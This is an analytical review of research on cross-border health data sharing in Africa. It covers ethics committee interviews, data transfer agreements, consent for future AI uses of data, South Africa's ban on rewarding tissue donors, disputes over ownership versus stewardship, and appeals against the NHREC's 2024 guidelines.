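For *Cross-border data sharing through the lens of research ethics committee members*, Cengiz, Kabanda and Moodley (2024) interviewed 20 REC members, each from a different country, to find out why REC members struggled with these reviews. Thirteen sat on institutional committees and seven on national ones. The team recruited them through Stellenbosch's networks, the earlier survey, web searches and referrals. Cengiz held the interviews online, in English, between June 2022 and February 2023, and they lasted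 about 45 minutes on average.

Several respondents had dealt with cases that a transfer agreement or a better consent form might have prevented. One told of a student who took hospital specimens abroad for a PhD without the patients' consent. Another complained that foreign teams brought in local researchers while waiting for approval, then published without crediting them. A third had refused a journal's request for interview transcripts from people living with HIV because readers might have recognised them. Others had received requests for data from researchers who had not yet written a protocol.

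Interviewees disagreed over whether each country should have a single data transfer agreement or let institutions write their own. Supporters of a national agreement thought it would remove inequities between institutions and reduce reliance on foreign rules. One interviewee, from a country with no framework for data sharing, explained that the ethics committee depends on guidance from the person who wants the data. A national agreement would give a weak institution terms that it did not have to negotiate. An opponent thought it "almost impossible to plug all the gaps" at national level, because a country would first have to settle which data the agreement covers, who may use them and for what.

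Both concerns are reasonable, and an agreement with compulsory core terms and schedules for each project could address much of both. South Africa has partly done this for samples, since institutions must base their agreements on the ministerial MTA. But Thaldar and colleagues found the MTA's clauses on privacy and benefit sharing too vague to help much. If a national form had similar faults, they would carry over into every institution's agreements.

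Other scholars have made a fuller case for a South African national DTA. In June 2022, Safia Mahomed and six co-authors, including the president of the South African Medical Research Council, argued in Daily Maverick's *Why South Africa needs a national Data Transfer Agreement for health research* that POPIA concentrates on privacy and consent and gives little attention to discrimination, dignity or the right to benefit from scientific progress. They also considered the national MTA very limited on data, and wanted a national DTA to cover these ethical matters as well as legal ones. The Council and the Department of Science and Innovation planned a public discussion of the idea for 23 June. A national DTA could also spare each university from drafting its own clauses to satisfy section 72, although Mahomed and her co-authors do not make that argument.

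The interviewees also disagreed over whether to combine the data transfer agreement with the material transfer agreement (MTA). Supporters argued that one document should cover both because data come from samples. Opponents feared that reviewers would focus on one part and neglect the other. One supporter conceded that people sometimes request only data or only samples. South Africa's national MTA does not cover data sent without samples, so a combined form would help there only if it also covered such transfers.

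There was less dispute about what a DTA should contain. Between them, the interviewees wanted it to state:

- what kind of data the sender is providing, and for what purpose
- who may have access to the data
- where and for how long the recipient will store them, and how it will dispose of them
- how the partners will publish and collaborate
- what benefit the research will bring
- who is accountable for anonymity and security, with a signed commitment
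- how someone will monitor the recipient's use of the data.

Most of these terms would help a South African sender meet section 72, but they do not include the explicit limit on onward transfers that the section also requires. A carefully drafted clause on access might cover this. The request for monitoring addresses the weakness that the Sanger case exposed.

Opinions also differed on who should review a DTA. Some trusted RECs because their members have varied skills. Others preferred lawyers or a data access committee, a body that decides who may use stored data. One interviewee doubted that REC members generally have the skills for the task and wanted a well-funded data access committee with legal and ethical expertise. Another did not know what such a committee was. In the earlier survey, 64% said their institution did not have one.

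Interviewees agreed much more on the need for training. They felt that their committees lacked the expertise to review data-sharing protocols, and some wanted a compulsory minimum of training before anyone joins an REC. Cengiz and colleagues go further and recommend accreditation. They did not test members' knowledge or compare trained committees with untrained ones, so the interviews show that interviewees wanted training but not how much it would improve reviews.

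Because only one person from each country was interviewed, readers cannot tell whether answers differ because of the country or the person. The paper also does not name the countries, so readers cannot identify the views of anyone who works under POPIA. The interviews are good evidence of the arguments that a drafter of a DTA would have to answer, but they cannot show which side has more support among REC members. The study did not examine whether a DTA, national or institutional, had prevented misuse.

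### Consent to AI uses that nobody can yet describe

Informed consent depends on telling people what will happen to their data. Cengiz and colleagues argue that this becomes very difficult once others may use the data to develop artificial intelligence. Suppose a team collects chest X-rays for a tuberculosis study, and ten years later another group uses them to train a program that predicts heart disease. The first team could not have described that use on its consent form, because nobody had thought of it.

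Biobanks have long had this problem, but AI adds to it in two ways. An algorithm can draw new information from an old dataset, so participants may reveal more than they or the researchers realised at the time of consent. Even when the purpose is known, researchers may be unable to explain how a complex model reaches its results. The authors conclude that fully informed consent is currently unrealistic in such cases.

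They say researchers may need to ask participants for consent again if the original consent no longer covers the new use. One interviewee said, "Anything beyond the primary objective of collection requires informing participants." Another pointed out that researchers often cannot trace participants to sign a new form, and did not know how to solve this.

Broad consent lets an REC decide on each new use, so researchers don't have to find participants again. But the committee has to understand each project, and the risks may not be apparent when it reviews the protocol, because no one has used the algorithm yet. According to *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium*, the unpaid members of Mozambique's national ethics committee, for example, receive a growing number of increasingly complex protocols that use AI, still meet in person to review paper documents, and have gaps in their knowledge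 of the ethical issues. Cengiz and colleagues suggest data access committees as an alternative, since these should have more technical expertise.

The legal dispute over broad consent makes the problem harder in South Africa. If the word "specific" in POPIA rules out consent to unspecified research, a form that mentions only "future AI research" would probably fail too. Relying on the Act's research ground instead might be lawful, but half of Moodley's 200 participants wanted researchers to ask them each time.

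### Researchers on data as currency and on trust

Moodley's team also interviewed 16 health researchers from 16 countries, including South Africa, between July 2022 and April 2023. *Data as scientific currency* (Chabilall, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the obstacles to data sharing, and *Trust as moral currency* (Brown, Chabilall and colleagues, 2024) sets out the remedies the researchers proposed. Cengiz and Moodley co-wrote both papers. Both draw on the same interviews, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

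The word "currency" came from an interviewee who explained that researchers turn data into publications, and publications into promotion and recognition. Giving data away early can therefore end a researcher's career. Many feared being "scooped" by others who publish a result first, often because they have more staff and can analyse the data faster. Another interviewee complained that funders might allow only a year after a study ends before the data must become public, enough time for one or two papers. In one consortium under a National Institutes of Health sharing policy, only two members had been willing to share.

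POPIA protects the people whom data describe, although Chabilall and colleagues write that it protects researchers' interests by controlling the irregular sale of data. A researcher who loses a publication to a faster rival has no claim under the Act unless the data are also that researcher's own personal information. Protection from scooping has to come from contracts and funders' rules. The interviewees suggested an embargo of two or three years, a requirement to ask the original investigator's permission, and proper acknowledgement of those who collected the data.

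Many of the researchers wanted national rules to come first, with institutional agreements built on them, because national rules are legally binding and fit local conditions. The REC members who favoured a national DTA took a similar position, though the researchers were mostly discussing laws and guidelines. The researchers also doubted that current oversight works. One said that an REC will ask how a project will benefit the population but that nobody checks afterwards.

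The interviews only partly support Brown and colleagues' conclusion that trust and research integrity matter more than the security that laws and guidelines provide. The researchers interviewed wanted honesty and openness from their partners, but they also wanted binding rules, and one insisted on a data protection act before any guideline. The team reports that answers had become repetitive by the sixteenth interview, which suggests the worries are shared across several countries. However, the researchers came mainly from professional networks and referrals, and those with the worst experiences may have been keener to talk.

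One interviewee's experience shows the limits of personal trust. This researcher had worked with San communities in the Kalahari, returned to share the findings with them, and given the San Council half of a cash award for a publication. The researcher was willing to promise a community a share of any commercial gain, but worried about what would happen if other scientists later made money from the data. The promise would bind those scientists only if the first team wrote it into the DTA and required every later recipient to accept the same term.

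## Disputes with legal scholars over transfers, benefit sharing and ownership

Moodley's team has argued directly with a group of lawyers around Donrich Thaldar, at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, over transfer law. The same lawyers question whether research participants may receive a share of the gains, and they insist that institutions can own samples and data. Their main opponent on ownership is the National Health Research Ethics Council (NHREC), as Moodley has written much less about ownership.

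### The exchange over transfer law

The argument began with *Data sharing governance in sub-Saharan Africa during public health emergencies* (2022), by Dirk Brand, Jerome Singh, Annelize Nienaber McKay, Nezerith Cengiz and Moodley. They compared data export rules in the sub-Saharan countries that publish the most public health research. They rated South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda as strict and Nigeria as moderate, and called Ghana's protection inadequate. Because differences between countries can slow data sharing in an emergency, they asked Africa's data protection authorities to write standard contract clauses and templates.

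The ratings do not always fit the authors' own definitions. They define a moderate country as one that accepts any of several grounds for export and requires neither notice to the authorities nor their approval. In their table, they rate Uganda as strict although they describe it in roughly those terms, and Nigeria as moderate although they describe it as requiring official authorisation.

In November 2023 Thaldar and five co-authors published five corrections in the same journal, and Brand's team replied in the same issue. The most important correction for South African researchers was that Brand and colleagues had cited only section 72 of POPIA, omitting section 57 on prior authorisation. The omission was real, but Thaldar's group overstated the point by saying that South African law currently requires prior authorisation for transfers of health data. Their reasons were that the Regulator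 had published no list of adequate countries and that no research code was in force.

Brand's team replied that a sender needs no authorisation if the receiving country provides adequate protection. The wording of section 57 supports this reply, because the test is whether a country provides such protection, not whether it is on a list, and the Regulator's later guidance supports it too. Citing section 57 would have helped Brand's team, since without it their table gives little reason to rate South Africa as strict.

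Thaldar's group was right about the research code, because Brand and colleagues had called the Academy of Science of South Africa's code binding when it was still a draft. Brand and colleagues replied that "the Code" was the Academy's own name for the draft, but that does not explain why they called it binding.

Brand and colleagues wrote that Ghana's Data Protection Act has no provisions on cross-border transfers. Thaldar's group answered that the Act's general rules cover exports, because it defines processing to include transmitting data. They added that health data may leave Ghana only with consent or for medical purposes, which include health research. Brand's team stood by its rating because the Act sets no specific conditions for transfers abroad, but did not address the rule on health data. Ghana therefore does restrict these exports, but neither side cited a provision requiring a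 sender to check how well a foreign university running its own study will protect the data.

The correction on Nigeria was also sound. Under the regulation then in force, officials decided which countries gave adequate protection, and anyone could send data to those countries. Sending data to other countries required a ground such as consent. Brand's team replied that an adequacy decision was a form of authorisation, but approving a country is different from approving a transfer. Nigeria has since replaced the regulation with a 2023 Act.

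Kenya waives both consent and the data commissioner's authorisation in certain health situations. Brand's team replied, correctly, that an exception does not weaken a strict system. But their article was about health emergencies, so readers needed to know about this exception.

Thaldar's group agreed with the article's recommendations, especially the call for standard clauses and data transfer agreement (DTA) templates. The two sides differ mainly over who should write them. Brand and colleagues wanted data protection authorities to write them, while lawyers at the University of KwaZulu-Natal began writing a template in 2022.

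Brand and colleagues also listed nine minimum terms for a DTA, including its purpose, who may access the data, ethics clearance and how to settle disputes. The list omits benefit sharing, which other scholars had proposed including. Brand and colleagues answered that data protection laws exist to protect personal information, not to regulate research ethics as such. Moodley can consistently hold this view and still think that researchers have an ethical duty to share benefits.

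### Whether donors may share in the gains

Moodley argues for benefit sharing on grounds of fairness, a concern she and her co-authors also raised about access to omicron vaccines. She and 11 others wrote *An optimistic vision for biosciences in South Africa* (Pepper, Dandara and colleagues, 2019) in reply to an article by Thaldar and two others. The reply counts access to the benefits of research among the interests that respect for persons protects, and links benefit sharing to equity and distributive justice. *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa* makes the related point that the country's persistent inequalities could allow further exploitation.

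Thaldar and Shozi (2023) argue in *Is benefit sharing with research participants lawful in South Africa?* that rewarding tissue donors is a crime. Under section 60(4) of the National Health Act, people who donate blood, blood products, tissue or gametes commit an offence if they accept a "financial or other reward" for doing so, although they may recover their reasonable costs. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both. The Act does not define "reward", so they use the dictionary meaning, which covers anything given in recognition of a service. Researchers and administrators who arrange a reward could be guilty as accessories, and any agreement to provide it would be void. Thaldar and Shozi found no reported prosecution.

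Thaldar and Shozi consider two ways around the ban. A court might read it in light of the Act's stated aims, which include equity, but they think the wording is too clear for that. Participants might instead argue that the ban infringes their dignity, because everyone else involved in research may profit. The state could answer that the ban keeps the human body out of commerce and protects vulnerable people. They conclude that only Parliament can solve the problem, but they do not claim that the present law is the better policy.

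Their legal argument therefore does not refute Moodley's ethical one. Under a 2008 Act on publicly financed research, researchers are entitled to a share of the revenue from intellectual property they create, but the people whose blood made the work possible are not. It is reasonable to call that unfair. Because of the ban, however, researchers who follow Moodley and Kleinsmidt's advice to discuss benefit sharing would have to tell blood donors that they cannot have a share of the profits, even though some participants in Moodley's survey wanted one.

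The ban's reach depends partly on who receives the benefit. It clearly covers individual donors who receive cash, royalties or free medicine for donating. Small tokens may be too trivial to prosecute, but the limit is low. In a 2002 theft case, a court held that goods worth R59.66, or about R160 in 2023 money, were not trivial. Some writers count reporting results to participants as benefit sharing, but it must be lawful because health research regulations require researchers to report results to those with a stake in the study, as Thaldar and colleagues noted in 2020.

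Thaldar and Shozi give a new clinic for a community as an example of a reward too large to ignore. Yet they accept that donors may use a new medicine available to everyone, because they receive it as members of society and not as donors. A resident who gave blood and later visits a clinic open to the whole district seems to be in the same position. They could answer that the sponsor built the clinic there only because residents gave blood. But section 60(4) covers what a donor receives for a donation, and courts tend to read criminal prohibitions narrowly. A clinic open to all is therefore probably legally safer than Thaldar and Shozi suggest, though one reserved for participants would not be.

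Institutions have the most freedom to receive benefits, because a university that receives them is not being rewarded for donating its own tissue. Thaldar himself accepts that research institutions may share benefits. A foreign partner could train South African scientists, provide equipment or share patent revenue. It could not simply pay for samples, since the Act also restricts trade in tissue. Sharing benefits with institutions strengthens local science but may give the participants nothing.

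As worded, the ban does not cover data given without tissue. A participant who answers a questionnaire or lets a team use a chest X-ray has donated nothing that section 60(4) lists. An ethics committee might still object that a large payment pressures poor people to take part, but the payment would not be a crime under this section. If the same study also takes blood, the team would have to show that it is not rewarding the blood donation.

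Genetic data are different because they come from a sample. *Open science and human genetic data* concludes that section 60(4) therefore restricts benefit sharing in genetic research. This is right when researchers collect the sample themselves, but less clear when a patient gives them a file that a clinic has already produced, because the patient has given them no tissue.

### Ownership and stewardship

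The NHREC's 2024 guidelines state that nobody can privately own human biological material or data under South African law. In *Why the South African National Health Research Ethics Council is wrong* (2025), Thaldar and two co-authors ask the council to delete the statement. They argue that it conflicts with established law, university policies and the guidelines of the Health Professions Council, which regulates doctors.

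The legal case for ownership is stronger for samples than for data. *Forcing a square into a circle* (Esselaar, Swales, Thaldar and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who provide tissue for research donate it, and that a donation transfers ownership. Regulations from 2012 also give whoever lawfully acquires the material exclusive rights in it. These rules are hard to reconcile with the NHREC's position.

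Thaldar's group argues that someone can own a computer file of data, much as people own digital money, because the file exists separately from other things, has value and is under human control. In their view, the institution that produced the file is in the best position to become its owner, subject to the privacy rights of the people it describes. Esselaar and colleagues admit that data ownership is not yet well established in law, so they want contracts to state it expressly.

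They add a moral argument from John Locke, who held that people should own what their labour produces. Universities pay for the equipment and staff that turn samples into data. But participants contribute too, so Locke's principle does not obviously favour the university alone.

Thaldar's group also believes ownership protects African institutions from exploitation. *The anatomy of a data transfer agreement for health research* (2024) gives the example of a collaborator who copies a file to a memory stick, deletes the university's original and claims the data. A university that owned the data could use the civil and criminal remedies for property, but one that had disclaimed ownership would have to rely on its contract.

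This matters because an owner can often reclaim property from whoever has it, even without a contract. Ownership might therefore have given Stellenbosch a direct claim to the samples that reached the Sanger Institute, though English law would have affected the outcome. Owning a data file is less useful because someone who misuses data usually copies it and leaves the original in place. To stop the copying, the university would normally need a contract, privacy law or intellectual property rights.

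Esselaar and colleagues also fear that rules meant to protect Africans from exploitation could hold back African biotechnology companies, which need clear ownership to license data. This concern is serious. But their approach, combined with the ban on rewarding donors, would let companies profit from data while the donors received nothing, which is what advocates of benefit sharing object to.

The alternative is stewardship, in which an institution looks after samples or data and controls access without claiming to own them. It suits participants who want a continuing say in how researchers use what they have given, as many in Moodley's survey did. *Regulation of genomic and biobanking research in Africa* found that ethics documents in Botswana, Ghana, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda make the collecting institution a custodian that holds the samples in trust for the participants and the government.

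Esselaar and colleagues object that a steward without ownership has no effective legal powers and that stewardship has no place in the relevant South African law. But they accept that an owner can also act as a steward. A contract could recognise a university as owner and still forbid it from reusing data without ethics approval. The disagreement is sharper over data that no longer identify anyone, because POPIA does not limit what an owner does with them. Esselaar and colleagues see no sense in a duty to safeguard such data, but the Sanger case suggests that a community may still object to how others use the data.

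Two model agreements reflect these positions. Lawyers at KwaZulu-Natal wrote a DTA template. The NHREC drafted a revision of the national material transfer agreement (MTA) and sent it to ethics committees in August 2023, but did not publish it. Esselaar and colleagues, who oppose the draft, describe its terms.

| | DTA template | Draft revised MTA |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Data | Samples and the data associated with them |
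| Status of the providing institution | Owner of the data | Steward "entrusted by the Participant to safeguard and protect the Material" |
| Use | Voluntary | Revises a form that institutions must use |

If the Cape Town team sent blood samples with genomic files and used both documents, its university could own the files under one document but be only their steward under the other. Esselaar and colleagues would avoid this by removing data from the MTA.

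Many institutions leave ownership of the data unsettled. *The anatomy of a data transfer agreement for health research* reviewed 24 agreements from around the world, only two of them African. Sixteen mentioned ownership, but only six clearly provided for ownership of the data themselves. The review treats this lack of clarity as a defect. It also suggests that institutions can agree to share data without deciding who owns them.

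Moodley does not appear to have published a legal argument about who owns samples or data. Her finding that participants felt they owned their samples describes their beliefs, not her view of the law. She came closest to such an argument in the 2019 reply with Pepper and colleagues, in which they defended the idea that the state could act as custodian of genomic resources, as it does for natural resources. They recommended further debate on "custodianship/ownership" and did not choose between the two. Brand and colleagues list ownership among the legal barriers to data sharing but do not say who the owner is.

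The NHREC's position should not be attributed to Moodley either. She once sat on the council, but the National Department of Health's *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024) does not list her among the members who worked on the revision. Anne Pope and Melodie Labuschaigne, two of her co-authors on the 2019 reply, are listed.

### The appeals against the 2024 guidelines

In mid-2024 Thaldar appealed to the Minister of Health against the statement on ownership, after the NHREC had not answered two of his letters. Colleagues lodged two more appeals. In one, they objected that the guidelines endorse benefit sharing without explaining the limits in section 60(4). In the other, they argued that the council has no mandate to interpret POPIA and had confused matters by redefining terms such as "de-identified".

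The complaint about terms is fair, because researchers need a single definition. The complaint about the mandate seems weaker where the guidelines only call for an ethics committee to ask whether a transfer complies with POPIA, since that leaves the Information Regulator's authority intact.

Thaldar, a party to the dispute, claimed in August 2025 that the disputed passages had been without legal force since the appeals began. He relied on a rule of South African administrative law that an appeal suspends a decision unless legislation provides otherwise, and he found no exception in the National Health Act or the council's regulations. The rule is easiest to apply to a decision about a particular person or company, such as the refusal of a licence. It is less clear whether an appeal can also suspend a few passages of national guidelines.

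The NHREC does not appear to have answered this claim in public. Before finalising the guidelines, it did respond to an opinion piece in which Thaldar and Staunton argued that the draft did not align with POPIA. In a statement carried by Medical Brief, the council called the criticism unfounded and premature because it was still reviewing comments. In what appears to be that piece, also in Medical Brief, Thaldar and Staunton expected the Academy's code alone to govern personal data in research once the Regulator approved it. The Regulator never approved the code, so that argument no longer applies.

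Version 3.2 of the council's NDoH guidelines, which took effect in May 2026, still describes them as binding on all health research in South Africa. Its list of amendments includes no change on ownership and no reference to the appeals, and its chapter on artificial intelligence still requires evidence of equitable benefit sharing. *Research Ethics Training* (2026), from the Wits Human Research Ethics Committee (Medical), relies on the new version to require training, a rule nobody has appealed against. By late 2026 the Minister did not appear to have published a decision on any of the three appeals.

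In a separate challenge, Bellengére and Bellengére (2025) argue in *Irregular appointment of the NHREC* that the Minister appointed the council unlawfully. The rules require a call for nominations in the *Government Gazette* and a national newspaper. The last compliant call they found was from 2006, and for the current council they found only a June 2023 notice on the Department's website. They also work at KwaZulu-Natal, and one of them co-wrote the critique of the draft MTA, but anyone can check their claim against the *Gazette*. If they are right, a court could set aside the guidelines as a whole. But the irregularity does not cancel them by itself, so an ethics committee that ignored them now would be taking a risk.
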